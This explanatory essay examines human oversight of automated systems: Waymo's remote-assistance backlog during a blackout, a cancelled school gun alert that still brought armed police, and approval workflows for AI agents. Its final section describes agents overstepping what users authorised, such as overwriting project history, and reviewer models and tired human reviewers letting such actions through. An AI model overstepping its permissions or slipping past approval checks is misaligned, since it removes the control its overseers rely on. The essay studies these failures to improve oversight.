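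Waymo also reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, so they could often handle such junctions. But neither this figure nor the 96% measures how long the cars stood still. A car that blocked a junction for half an hour and then drove on counts toward the 96%, and its crossing may also be among the 7,000. Stalled Waymos blocked public transport in at least seven places and delayed one transit vehicle by 41 minutes.

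At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and said it had updated its cars to cross dark junctions more decisively, given hotline staff more training and introduced a system for ranking urgent problems. It declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic, how many remote staff it had relative to its fleet, or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster. The published figure of 70 agents gives a rough ratio of staff to cars, but it doesn't show how many agents could answer this kind of request that evening.

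The lengths of the stops would be the most useful missing figures. If most stops lasted three minutes, the main problem was a few badly placed cars, but if many lasted thirty, Waymo had far too little capacity for a blackout. Waymo has given the durations to the state commission but claims confidentiality, so the city cannot check which was the case.

### How the queue grows

Remote staff can fall behind quickly when requests surge. Suppose 20 agents take 30 seconds per request, so they can handle 40 a minute, and 10 requests normally arrive each minute. If a blackout raises this to 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 a minute and reaches 600 after half an hour. A new request then has to wait 600 ÷ 40 = 15 minutes for an agent.

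| Minutes since the blackout began | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 200 | 5 min |
| 20 | 400 | 10 min |
| 30 (surge ends) | 600 | 15 min |
| 40 | 300 | 7.5 min |
| 50 | 0 | 0 |

After the surge, agents clear 40 requests a minute while 10 new ones arrive, so they need another 20 minutes to catch up. The example assumes that agents answer in order and that no car resolves its own question. Some cars would actually drop out of the queue, but stalled cars would block others and cause new requests. Smith noticed some robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in images of the blackout.

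These 20 agents would seem more than enough on an ordinary day. If the 10 requests a minute come from 1,000 cars that each send one about every 100 minutes, independently of one another, the chance of more than 40 arriving in any given minute is less than one in a trillion. That calculation doesn't apply during a blackout, which gives all the cars the same problem at the same time. Staffing assumptions in chemical plants fail in the same way during alarm floods, because one fault can set off hundreds of alarms.

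The average response time would barely show the problem. In a 30-day month with one such blackout, the staff handle about 433,500 requests. The blackout delays 2,000 of them by an average of 7.5 minutes, which raises the monthly average from 30 seconds to about 32. A company could accurately report that it answers within "a matter of seconds" even if some of its cars had blocked junctions for 15 minutes. The longest wait in the worst hour of the year would be a better measure.

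### Shortening the wait

In the example, 30 agents could keep up with the surge, but the company would need only 5 of them at normal times. Training other employees to help in an emergency would cost less than keeping all 30 agents on staff, provided those employees could start within minutes.

Reducing the number of requests may be cheaper still. If a third of the cars in the example no longer needed confirmation, requests would fall to 40 a minute and the backlog would stop growing. Waymo's software update takes this approach by telling cars about regional power outages, so they can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out more decisively.

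Whether this is safe depends on how often the confirmations prevented a mistake. If agents almost always agreed with the car, dropping the check removes little protection. Senator Edward J. Markey asked Waymo what proportion of requests led to human input that changed the car's plan, but the company withheld the answer as confidential. Agents can also be wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Markey's office, cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent.

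Agents could also answer requests from many cars at once. If one agent confirms that every signal in a district is dark, agents no longer need to reply to hundreds of cars separately. A mistake would then affect all of those cars, so a second agent should check the answer first. Two one-minute checks would still take far less time than 600 separate replies.

Agents should also answer some requests out of order. A car in front of an ambulance should not wait behind 600 others, but agents can give it priority only if they know about the ambulance. This requires a hotline whose staff the company does not reassign when requests from cars surge. Smith adds that clearing a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

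Finally, the length of the queue could determine where the car waits. If the expected wait is longer than, say, a minute, the car could pull over before it reaches the junction. A two-minute wait could also be the signal to call in extra staff and stop accepting passengers. In the example, the wait reaches two minutes just 4 minutes into the blackout.

### Passengers who do not answer

Remote staff also deal with passengers who don't respond at the end of a ride. According to Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*, staff speak to the passenger through the car's speakers and look through the interior cameras. If the passenger still doesn't respond, company rules often require staff to call 911.

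Austin recorded 99 such calls in Waymo's first nine months there, about one every three days. If staff can't tell whether the passenger is breathing, dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack. About 3% of the calls end with a trip to hospital. Officials in Austin said San Francisco had 250 such incidents in 2025.

Silence is weaker evidence of an emergency here than with a wearable defibrillator, but the share of useful alerts, 3%, is still higher than the 1% that Bonafide and colleagues found on a children's ward. Checking takes more staff time here, because a 911 call can occupy an ambulance crew, while a nurse may only have to look through a door. If each call took a crew half an hour (an invented figure), the 99 calls would take about 50 crew-hours, or 17 for each passenger taken to hospital.

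That is a small burden if one of the three would otherwise have died, but a large one if all three were just very drunk. The 3% figure doesn't show whether the burden is justified, because some passengers who went to hospital may not have needed urgent care, and paramedics may have successfully treated others in the car. Crews may also be unavailable to someone else while they wake a sleeping passenger, and these figures would not include any resulting harm.

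A long response window makes both problems worse. Ditto Kasendar fell asleep during a six-minute ride in Los Angeles. A remote agent repeatedly tried to wake him before calling 911, and firefighters opened the door nearly an hour after the ride had ended. The delay did not prevent an unnecessary emergency call, and it would probably have killed a passenger whose heart had stopped.

A better window would depend on what the agent can see. If the agent can't confirm that the passenger is breathing, they should call 911 at once. If the passenger is clearly breathing and shows no other sign of illness, the company could send an employee to knock on the window. An agent would have to keep watching in the meantime, since a passenger who has taken an overdose may stop breathing later. Ten minutes of watching takes as much of an agent's time as 20 requests in the queue example, so the company would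 need separate staff for this during a blackout.

A car can also alert staff without first waiting for a passenger's answer. In December 2025, a Waymo in San Francisco detected "unusual activity" while its passenger was giving birth, and a remote agent called her and then 911.

Companies currently have little financial reason to reduce unnecessary calls, because the city pays for the ambulance and a missed emergency could be disastrous for them. Smith told Transport Topics that local governments are "massively subsidizing" automated driving in this way. Charging companies for unnecessary calls would encourage them to send their own staff to sleeping passengers, but it could also make agents hesitate when a passenger is ill. Charging only for calls about passengers the agent could see breathing would reduce that risk.

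### Response times in law

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules based on AB 1777, a 2024 state law, that require companies to respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds. When local officials declare an emergency zone, companies have two minutes to direct their cars to leave it. According to Digital Policy Alert, the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026.

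The 30-second rule would have ended the 53-minute hold, but it might not have helped the ambulance. City staff first asked Waymo to move the car in its way at 5.28 pm, and 27 minutes later they were asking when Waymo's team would arrive. Answering a call promptly doesn't ensure that the car is moved, so a rule meant to prevent such delays would also limit how long a car may block an emergency vehicle.

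The two-minute rule has a similar gap. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes the duty as telling the fleet to leave or avoid the area. Cars already in the zone must then leave, but the two-minute limit covers only the instruction, and a car stuck waiting for advice may be unable to obey. Neither deadline limits how long a car may wait for an answer to its own request.

Texas tightened its rules in 2026 after robotaxis blocked first responders there too. According to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026), the new regulations require licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets. A plan can specify, for example, who may suspend the service and when, which a deadline for answering the phone does not. But an untested plan is of little use, and SFMTA wants California to make companies rehearse theirs with local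 agencies.

The US has no federal standards for remote assistance, according to Senator Edward J. Markey's office. In 2026 the office announced a bill that would regulate where remote staff work, their qualifications, what companies must report and how fast the connection must be. The rule on connection speed would have done little about the December backlog, when dispatchers and cars waited for minutes. A signal takes only about 0.15 seconds to travel between a Waymo and an agent in the US, or 0.25 seconds if the agent is abroad. Requiring companies to report how long cars wait would be more useful.

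Moon (2026), in *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*, reports that in July 2026 the federal road safety regulator identified a pattern of driverless cars interfering with first responders and demanded a solution from their makers. On 28 July, Congressman Kevin Mullin proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking first responders or driving through active crime scenes. Pho (2026), in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, links the proposal to a series of incidents in which Waymos stalled, ran out of battery or needed towing, most famously on the Fourth of July. The Fourth of July incidents happened three days after California's deadlines took effect.

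Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal regulator, want companies to obtain further permits as their fleets grow, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. California's new rules let the DMV restrict a company's fleet size when public safety requires it. The DMV could use this power to limit a fleet to the number of cars that the company's staff can handle in a blackout drill where every car requests help at once.

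## School gun detection: a cancelled alert that still brought armed police

At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, fifteen people received an automated gun alert, which reviewers cancelled as false within about two minutes. Armed police still came because the principal reported the alert without knowing it had been cancelled.

### From the camera to the police

Omnilert, a company in Virginia, sells software that searches footage from existing security cameras for objects that look like guns. When the software finds a likely match, Omnilert's monitoring staff look at the image before they pass it to the school (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*).

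According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained staff in the school system's safety department then either validate the alert and notify the police, or cancel it. After a cancellation, nobody should take further action. Other administrators and staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes".

The procedure is designed as an approval window, so police are supposed to come only if the safety department agrees. But everybody who receives an alert "for awareness" can call the police without the department.

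The school system introduced Omnilert in 2023 and had it in all 165 schools by spring 2024. Most of its alerts are false or harmless, which is usual for systems that detect rare events. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education found that the company's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, according to Matthews. Of the alerts that still reached the school system between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required anyone to notify the police. At these rates, about 400 of every 10,000 flagged objects would reach the school system, and fewer than 4 would require notifying the police.

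An alert nobody has reviewed is therefore very weak grounds for sending armed officers. The software was wrong less than 99% of the time, though, because some alerts were for replica weapons or other objects that deserved a closer look.

### Nineteen minutes on 20 October 2025

That evening, four football players were sitting outside the school after practice, waiting for a ride home. One of them, 16-year-old Taki Allen, had been eating Doritos. The times in the table come from Baltimore County Public Schools.

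| Time | Event | Since the cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| 7.04 pm | Omnilert issues an alert for review | |
| 7.05 to 7.06 pm | Two school safety officials and a police department liaison review the alert and cancel it | 0 |
| 7.17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours | 11 min |
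| 7.23 pm | The first officer arrives | 17 min |

The officers pointed their guns at the students, handcuffed them and found no weapon. Allen said about eight police cars came, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

Someone from the police department had helped cancel the alert 11 minutes before the precinct heard about it. Neither the resource officer nor the precinct seems to have known this, and nothing in the sequence of calls required them to check.

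The alert also became more alarming as people passed it on. At 7.04 it was a camera image that might show a gun, but by the time the first officer arrived it had become a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". An officer who hears that description has no reason to suspect that it is based on a 19-minute-old image of somebody's hand.

### What the Inspector General found

The Inspector General's office reported in November 2025 that five people in the school system and ten in the police department had received the alert, according to The Banner, a Baltimore newspaper. Only the safety department was supposed to decide how to respond. Principals with concerns were expected to contact that department directly.

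The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. The cancellation arrived as a separate text. Investigators thought someone using a phone to zoom in on the student's hand could miss it. The principal reported noticing the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to reach safety staff and speaking to police, who said officers had already cleared the school grounds.

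If the principal tried to reach safety staff before the 7.17 call, this was an attempt to follow the procedure, and nobody answered. The remedy would then be a phone line that somebody always answers, and more training for principals would do little.

Training was a weakness, but the report doesn't establish that this principal had none. The school system told investigators that it trained principals and assistant principals in person before activating Omnilert. Investigators could not verify this because the school system had no attendance logs. They also found that nobody had received individual training.

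The report also covered complaints that the software targeted students of colour. It found no bias, on the grounds that the software detects objects and doesn't take race or gender into account. The software raised the alert because of the position, angle and movement of Allen's hand, which held something that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes that race played a part. Software that doesn't use race as an input can still make more mistakes about some people than others, for example if it handles dark skin badly in poor light. Checking this would require comparing false alerts across groups of students. Davis also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which testing the software couldn't determine.

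The most useful finding for designers is that, according to WMAR, the school system loses control over the notifications once police are involved. Omnilert could send a cancellation to the fifteen people on its list, but not to a dispatcher who had heard about the alert by phone.

The Inspector General recommended that the safety department reconsider how many people receive alerts, that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees the same format, and that school executives and police train together regularly. The school system accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained all administrators that month.

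Retraining alone is a weak remedy. The Banner reports that staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023. If that means 2,000 over two years, the safety department handled nearly three a day, but the average school had only one every two months. A principal may therefore have to recall the procedure months after training, while looking at what might be a gunman outside the school. A large "CANCELLED" across the picture would not depend on the principal's memory.

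### The lawsuit and the replies

On 17 November 2026, the four students sued Omnilert, Baltimore County, its Board of Education and individual school and police officials. They allege negligence and unlawful stops and searches. The Lawyers' Committee, a civil rights organisation that represents them, says on its *Omnilert Litigation* page that they want damages and a court order. The order would bar the county and its schools from using Omnilert or similar systems until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff.

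Much of the complaint matches the official timeline, but no court has tested its other claims. Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's report on the complaint, lists several:

- The software gave a 90% probability that the object was a gun, and Omnilert's reviewers missed the mistake.
- The principal opened the alert more than ten minutes after the cancellation and sent a screenshot of it to the resource officer.
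- An officer thanked the students for not running away, because that "would have been a real problem".

The 90% figure, if correct, could mislead anyone who took it to mean that nine out of ten objects with that score are guns. That can't usually be true when fewer than 1 in 100 forwarded alerts need police. It would be more useful to tell a principal how often alerts with that score had turned out to be real.

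The complaint also exaggerates in saying that officials introduced the technology "with no standards or protocols" against false alerts (quoted in Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools*). The school system did have a protocol, and its reviewers followed it correctly, but the protocol did not cover someone reading the alert late and acting on it.

Omnilert apologised to the students after they sued, but defended its process. In WCBM's *Students sue Baltimore Co. schools and AI company* (2026), the company says it sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome. It also says that school staff cancelled the alert within about two minutes and "everyone who received it was notified". It took a similar position in 2025, calling the alert a "false positive" but saying that the system had responded as designed, according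 to the Baltimore Sun (2025).

The defence is reasonable for the cameras and the reviewers but weaker for the text messages, which are also part of the product. Omnilert counts people as notified once it has sent them a message, but the principal had not noticed its message.

The school system said it could not comment on pending litigation. The principal, the police and the school board did not immediately reply to the Guardian. A year earlier, the school system and the police had jointly promised reminders about the procedures, including the one for calls after school hours.

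Matthews reports that Omnilert also faces a lawsuit from a student injured in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025, who alleges that the software failed to detect the gunman's weapon before he fired. No court has established that either. If Omnilert makes the software more sensitive in response, schools will receive more false alerts, and cancelling them will matter more.

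### Alerting everyone at once

Designers can alert people one after another, as on a ship, or all at once. Alerting everyone at once is faster, and it works even if one person is asleep or in a meeting. But recipients read the message at different times, so some will act on information that others already know is wrong.

This risk grows with the number of recipients. Suppose that 12 people besides the three reviewers receive each alert, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting a cancelled alert to the police. Over 2,000 such alerts, they would make on average 12 × 2,000 ÷ 10,000 = 2.4 mistaken reports. With two extra recipients instead of 12, the expected number falls to 0.4. The 1 in 10,000 figure is invented, but the example shows that even very careful people will eventually make this mistake if enough of them receive enough alerts.

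A sequential design would send the alert to the safety department first, and to the principal and police only if a reviewer validated it. Under this design, the principal at Kenwood would never have seen the picture. Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses screen alerts this way.

Reviewers may not answer, so a sequential system needs a short timeout, perhaps 30 seconds before it alerts a second reviewer and another 30 before it alerts the principal and police. The message should then state that nobody has reviewed the image, so that officers know how weak the evidence is.

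### What a cancellation needs

Systems that alert many people at once can still be safe if a cancellation reaches everyone who has the alert, including people who got it second-hand. A screenshot keeps showing the original alert after it is cancelled. A link is safer if it always opens on the current status. Omnilert could also put the status on the image itself, so that zooming in cannot hide it.

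The system should confirm that people have read the cancellation. If someone has opened the alert but not the cancellation, the system can ring their phone until they open it. Following up with fifteen people after every false alarm is a lot of work, which is another reason to alert fewer people.

Someone also needs clear authority to decide. Baltimore County had given this authority to the safety department, but a principal who believes there is a gunman outside will feel obliged to act, even if the message says it is only for awareness. Forbidding principals to call the police would be dangerous. A better rule would let anyone report to the police what they have seen or heard themselves, but let only the safety department report what a camera has flagged.

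Reviewers can make mistakes too, and a cancellation that everybody obeys would be disastrous if the gun were real. The Lawyers' Committee proposes requiring designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. This makes sense for a second opinion on the same picture, but anyone with new evidence, such as a witness who has seen the gun, should be able to call the police at once.

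The system needs a separate rule for people who open an alert late. By 7.17, the picture was 13 minutes old. Even if it had shown a real gun, it would have been little help in locating the gunman by then. The system could lock an alert after, say, three minutes and then show only its outcome, or a number to call if no outcome has been recorded.

The Lawyers' Committee also wants cancellations to appear automatically in the police dispatch system, and dispatchers to check an alert's status before they send officers. This is probably the best single remedy, because it would work even if every recipient missed the text message. The precinct would have found the 7.06 cancellation when the resource officer called. If that check failed, the proposal that dispatchers tell officers when a call began with an AI alert would help, since officers might then look for a gun before drawing their weapons.

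### How much a two-minute review costs in a real attack

All of these checks take time, and shootings are often short. For their 2014 FBI report, *A Study of Active Shooter Incidents in the United States Between 2000 and 2013*, Pete Blair and Katherine Schweit could establish how long 63 attacks lasted. Of these, 44 ended within 5 minutes, including 23 within 2. Only about a quarter of all the attacks in the study took place at schools or universities, but school attacks can be just as quick. In Parkland, Florida, in 2018, a gunman shot 34 people in less than four minutes.

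The harm a review can do by delaying police depends on how long the gun is visible before the first shot. The table assumes that a review takes 2 minutes, the attack lasts 5 minutes, and police arrive 6 minutes after somebody reports the alert to them, as they did at Kenwood.

| Gun visible before the first shot | Police arrive without a review | Police arrive after a review |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 5 min 50 s after the first shot, too late | 7 min 50 s after, too late |
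| 3 minutes | 3 min after | 5 min after, as the attack ends |
| 5 minutes | 1 min after | 3 min after |
| 10 minutes | 4 min before | 2 min before |

If the gunman draws the weapon only seconds before firing, police arrive too late with or without the review. But if the gun is visible for 3 to 5 minutes beforehand, a two-minute review could lead to many more deaths.

Police could avoid the delay by setting off at once and letting the review finish while they drive. At Kenwood, the cancellation would have reached them about four minutes before they arrived, if the dispatcher had radioed it to them. But with nearly three alerts a day, officers would make hundreds of unnecessary trips a year and might stop hurrying. Each trip would also add a chance that a cancellation fails to reach them. Sending police at once would make more sense for the few alerts in which Omnilert's own reviewers are sure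 they can see a gun.

People inside the building can act much sooner than the police, which is a good reason to alert the principal at once. The principal can lock the outside doors within seconds and unlock them two minutes later if the alert was false. However, locking the doors would not protect students waiting outside and could trap them there with a gunman. The ten police recipients had less to gain from an unreviewed alert, since the safety department would call the police anyway if it validated the image.

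## AI agents that wait for human approval

At Kenwood High School, anyone who received the gun alert could act on it, whatever the reviewers had decided. Software that carries out the action itself can prevent this. An *AI agent* is a program in which a language model uses tools, for example to change files, send email or move money. The software around the model can hold an action until a person approves it.

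### How an agent pauses

Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* describes an agent asked to delete test data from a production database, which serves real customers. The language model analyses the request and proposes an action. If the action is risky, the software saves the agent's progress, gives the request a number and notifies a reviewer. The agent uses no computing power while it waits, and the timer for the reviewer's response survives a server restart. An approval counts only if it carries the number of the pending request, so a late reply to an earlier request can't approve the current one.

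An agent may pause for approval halfway through a task. If it has already emailed a customer, it shouldn't send the email again when it resumes. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes one solution for agents that write and run their own code. The software logs every completed step. After an approval, it runs the same code again but takes the results of the completed steps from the log instead of repeating them.

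If the reviewer refuses, the agent cancels the action or looks for another way to do the task. If the reviewer doesn't answer, the software can pass the request to somebody else or let it expire.

### What the software does when nobody answers

In Microsoft's tutorial *Approval Workflows*, the example agent may search documents without asking, must ask a person before it transfers money or sends email, and may never delete a database. Amazon Web Services' guidance, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, also reserves human review for risky actions. It tells customers to set a timeout, pass unanswered requests to other reviewers and, if nobody responds, fall back on something safe, usually blocking the action.

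HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight* covers agents that can control factory equipment. By default, a new agent carries out every action immediately, without asking anyone. If the customer turns on approval, the agent waits five minutes and, by default, proceeds if nobody responds, so a person has to reject an action within that time to stop it. HiveMQ recommends changing the timeout setting to "reject" for high-impact actions.

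| Software | Response window | Default on silence |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal, example agent | 5 minutes | Cancels the action |
| Microsoft, tutorial | 5 minutes | Refuses |
| AWS, guidance | No figure | Usually blocks the action |
| Cloudflare, expenses example | 7 days, with a reminder after 4 hours and a manager after 24 | Stops without processing the expense |
| HiveMQ, built-in setting | 5 minutes | Carries out the action |

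Three of the five use a five-minute window, but none of these documents reports how long reviewers take to answer. They describe default settings without showing that those settings work. At night, most requests would go unanswered for five minutes and be refused automatically, or approved automatically under HiveMQ's setting. HiveMQ recommends keeping the window shorter than the interval between the agent's runs. Otherwise, unanswered requests pile up, as they did for Waymo's remote staff.

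### Refusing, allowing and passing on

If nobody responds to an agent's request to make a payment, the right default is to refuse it. In Microsoft's example, an agent requests approval to transfer $5,000 to a supplier. If the request is refused, somebody can still make the payment the next day, whereas money sent to the wrong account may be gone. Suppose that 1 in 100 proposed transfers is wrong and loses the full sum, and that refusing a correct one costs $5 in staff time. Allowing unanswered transfers then costs an average of $50 per request (0.01 × $5,000), while refusing them costs about $5. Refusing is cheaper as long as more than about 1 in 1,000 transfers are wrong.

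An agent has little reason to ask for approval to search the company's published manuals, because the request could safely be approved automatically if nobody responded. Microsoft's example agent doesn't ask. It is better to let the agent read the manuals and keep a log.

Even read-only access can be harmful. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about the permissions they give to agents. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, but 61.7% would never let an agent see sensitive data. A rule that allows reading should therefore name the folders it covers.

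Passing an unanswered request to another reviewer suits changes to live systems. Suppose an agent asks to change the settings of a payment service on a weekday afternoon. An unreviewed change could break the service, and a refusal could hold up other people's work, but the reviewer may only be in a meeting. The software could ask a second engineer after 10 minutes and a manager after 30, then refuse the change after two hours. The first 10 minutes must be long enough for the reviewer to notice the message and read the change. The final refusal is needed because the manager may also be away.

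### When refusing does harm

Automatically refusing a request when nobody responds is safe only if doing nothing is safe, although Microsoft calls refusal the "safe default". Suppose a faulty update breaks an online shop's checkout at 3 am. An agent finds the cause in two minutes and proposes returning to the previous version. The reviewer is asleep, so the request expires after five minutes and the shop can't take orders until somebody wakes up.

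In a similar example from HiveMQ's documentation, an agent detects failed quality checks and asks to stop the production line. It marks the request as critical, waits 10 minutes and cancels the request if nobody responds. At 20 items a minute, the line makes 200 possibly faulty items during the window and another 1,200 in every hour after it. HiveMQ requires approval because stopping a line is expensive, but a supervisor should get the request before it lapses. If the fault could injure someone, an interlock should stop the line without waiting for approval.

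For outages, a team can approve some repairs in advance, depending on whether somebody can undo them. It might let the agent restart a server or restore the previous version without asking, but only once and on one service, and still require approval to delete data or change who has access. HiveMQ suggests asking whether anything outside the system will respond to the result before somebody can undo the action, as a customer might respond to an email. Even restoring an old version can fail this test, because the new version may already have changed the stored data into a form the old one can't read.

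### Approvals that go out of date

Suppose an agent asks at 6 pm to delete an old backup because a newer one exists. During the night, the newer backup turns out to be corrupt. The reviewer approves the request at 9 am, which is reasonable given what it says, but the agent would now delete the only good copy.

A relevant fact is more likely to change during a longer approval window. If the chance of a change were 1% an hour (an invented figure), it would be about 0.1% over five minutes, 21% over a day and 82% over Cloudflare's seven-day window.

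Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 security advisories about flaws, since fixed, in three agent products. In 12 of them, the human approval had never covered what the agent did. In the other five, the approval remained valid after the facts behind it had changed. Santos-Grueiro proposes checking, at the moment the agent acts, that the approval is still in force, that its reasons still hold and that it covers exactly this action.

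Software that rejects an approval whenever a version number has changed would block some safe actions. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent putting a validated snapshot of some data into use. A routine audit entry and a failed validation both change the snapshot's version number, but only the failed validation makes it unsafe. The software should check whether the snapshot is still valid instead of comparing version numbers.

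This works only if the designer knows which facts matter. If they don't, the approval can expire after a set time. *Approved Too Late* (2026) criticises existing safety checks because they judge an action when the agent proposes it and don't estimate how long that judgement will stay valid. Permission to restart a busy server might reasonably last ten minutes, while permission to pay a hotel bill might last a month.

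### Do people read what they approve?

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, accepted 93% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. A careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe, so these rates don't prove carelessness. But Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. People evidently do object when they have something worth reading, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

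In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they had been hired for a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests.

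The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files are at risk. That could explain the low overall rate, but not why the rate fell as sessions got longer. The decline resembles alert fatigue in nurses, with harmless requests in place of nuisance alarms.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of practitioners said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved them by default and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. The true figures are probably worse, since people tend to overstate how careful they are. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

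In June 2026, Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and engineer at Amazon Security, told *The Register* that human review "isn't necessarily the gold standard". He said that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly" a poor one. He offered no measurements, but Anthropic's experiment found the same pattern. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* and Hembree's *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (2026) both take their accounts from the *Register* interview, and Hembree gives more of the argument.

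Brandwine would replace the reviewer with "accountability end to end". Each agent has its own identity and narrow permissions, automated checks limit what it can do, and logs record who it acted for. If an agent's script causes an outage, its owner is responsible. This gives owners a reason to set up agents carefully, but holding someone responsible afterward doesn't prevent the outage, so the permissions and checks have to. Hembree points out that Amazon also profits if customers can run thousands of agents without waiting for people.

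Three months earlier, Amazon had added reviews of AI-assisted changes by senior engineers. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that four serious incidents had hit its retail website in one week. One outage lasted six hours and kept customers from checking out, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Amazon said that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed wrong advice that an agent took from an outdated internal wiki.

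The two positions are compatible because a senior engineer who examines a few changes a day has a different job from someone who clicks through hundreds of requests. But a person was already involved when the bad advice caused trouble, so a second reviewer would help only by checking where the advice came from.

### Asking less often

One remedy is to ask people only about actions that matter. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested two ways of doing this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each person supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

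| | Person decides every action | Model decides when to ask | Person sets rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unwanted actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

People were not more careful when they received fewer requests. The model in the middle column passed all seven unwanted actions to the person, who approved 46% of them. People in the last column could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions the agent asked about. Yan assigned some of this group after the random assignment had ended, so the comparison is not perfectly fair. In all three groups, many people approved actions that nobody had asked the agent to take.

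Eighteen requests are also too few to tire anyone much. A programmer who gets hundreds might benefit more from a reduction.

### Giving reviewers better information

Reviewers cannot judge some approval requests from the text alone. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the requests gave the reviewer too little information. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

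A request that would be harmless on its own can also be forbidden because of what came before it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies individual invoices into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so the reviewer can't see the problem without knowing how the agent made the file.

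The researchers tested four versions of the request on 80 volunteers, 20 for each version. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's instruction and full history added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
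| Same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The advantage of the single statement over the full history could be due to chance. Even in the best version, reviewers approved about a quarter of the forbidden requests, although they had more reason than usual to be suspicious because half of all requests were bad.

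Requests that give reviewers better information also take about twice as long to judge. A reviewer who gets 100 a day would spend 55 minutes on them instead of 27, while 10 a day would take less than 6 minutes. Few companies will pay for careful review of every action, so agents that send more informative requests also need to send fewer of them.

### Letting software review first

Anthropic's "auto mode" lets a second model, instead of a person, decide most requests. The agent can read and search files without these checks. A quick filter checks riskier actions, and a slower check reviews only the actions it flags. In 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the filter alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5%. Adding the second check reduced this to 0.4%.

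The tradeoff was that the full system missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. Anthropic found that the reviewing model usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

AWS advises against relying on a language model to classify risk if the model is given the same untrusted content as the agent, because that content could mislead both. Anthropic's reviewer partly meets this objection because it is given the user's messages and the proposed actions, but not the web pages and files the agent has read or the agent's explanations. AWS prefers fixed rules, which are easier to check but can't be used to determine whether a request to "clean up" covers a particular deletion.

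In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the dangerous commands. The testers approved 800 of those, and stopped only 6 of the commands that auto mode let through. Requiring both to approve a command would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. People who saw only the few doubtful cases might do better, but the experiment didn't test that.

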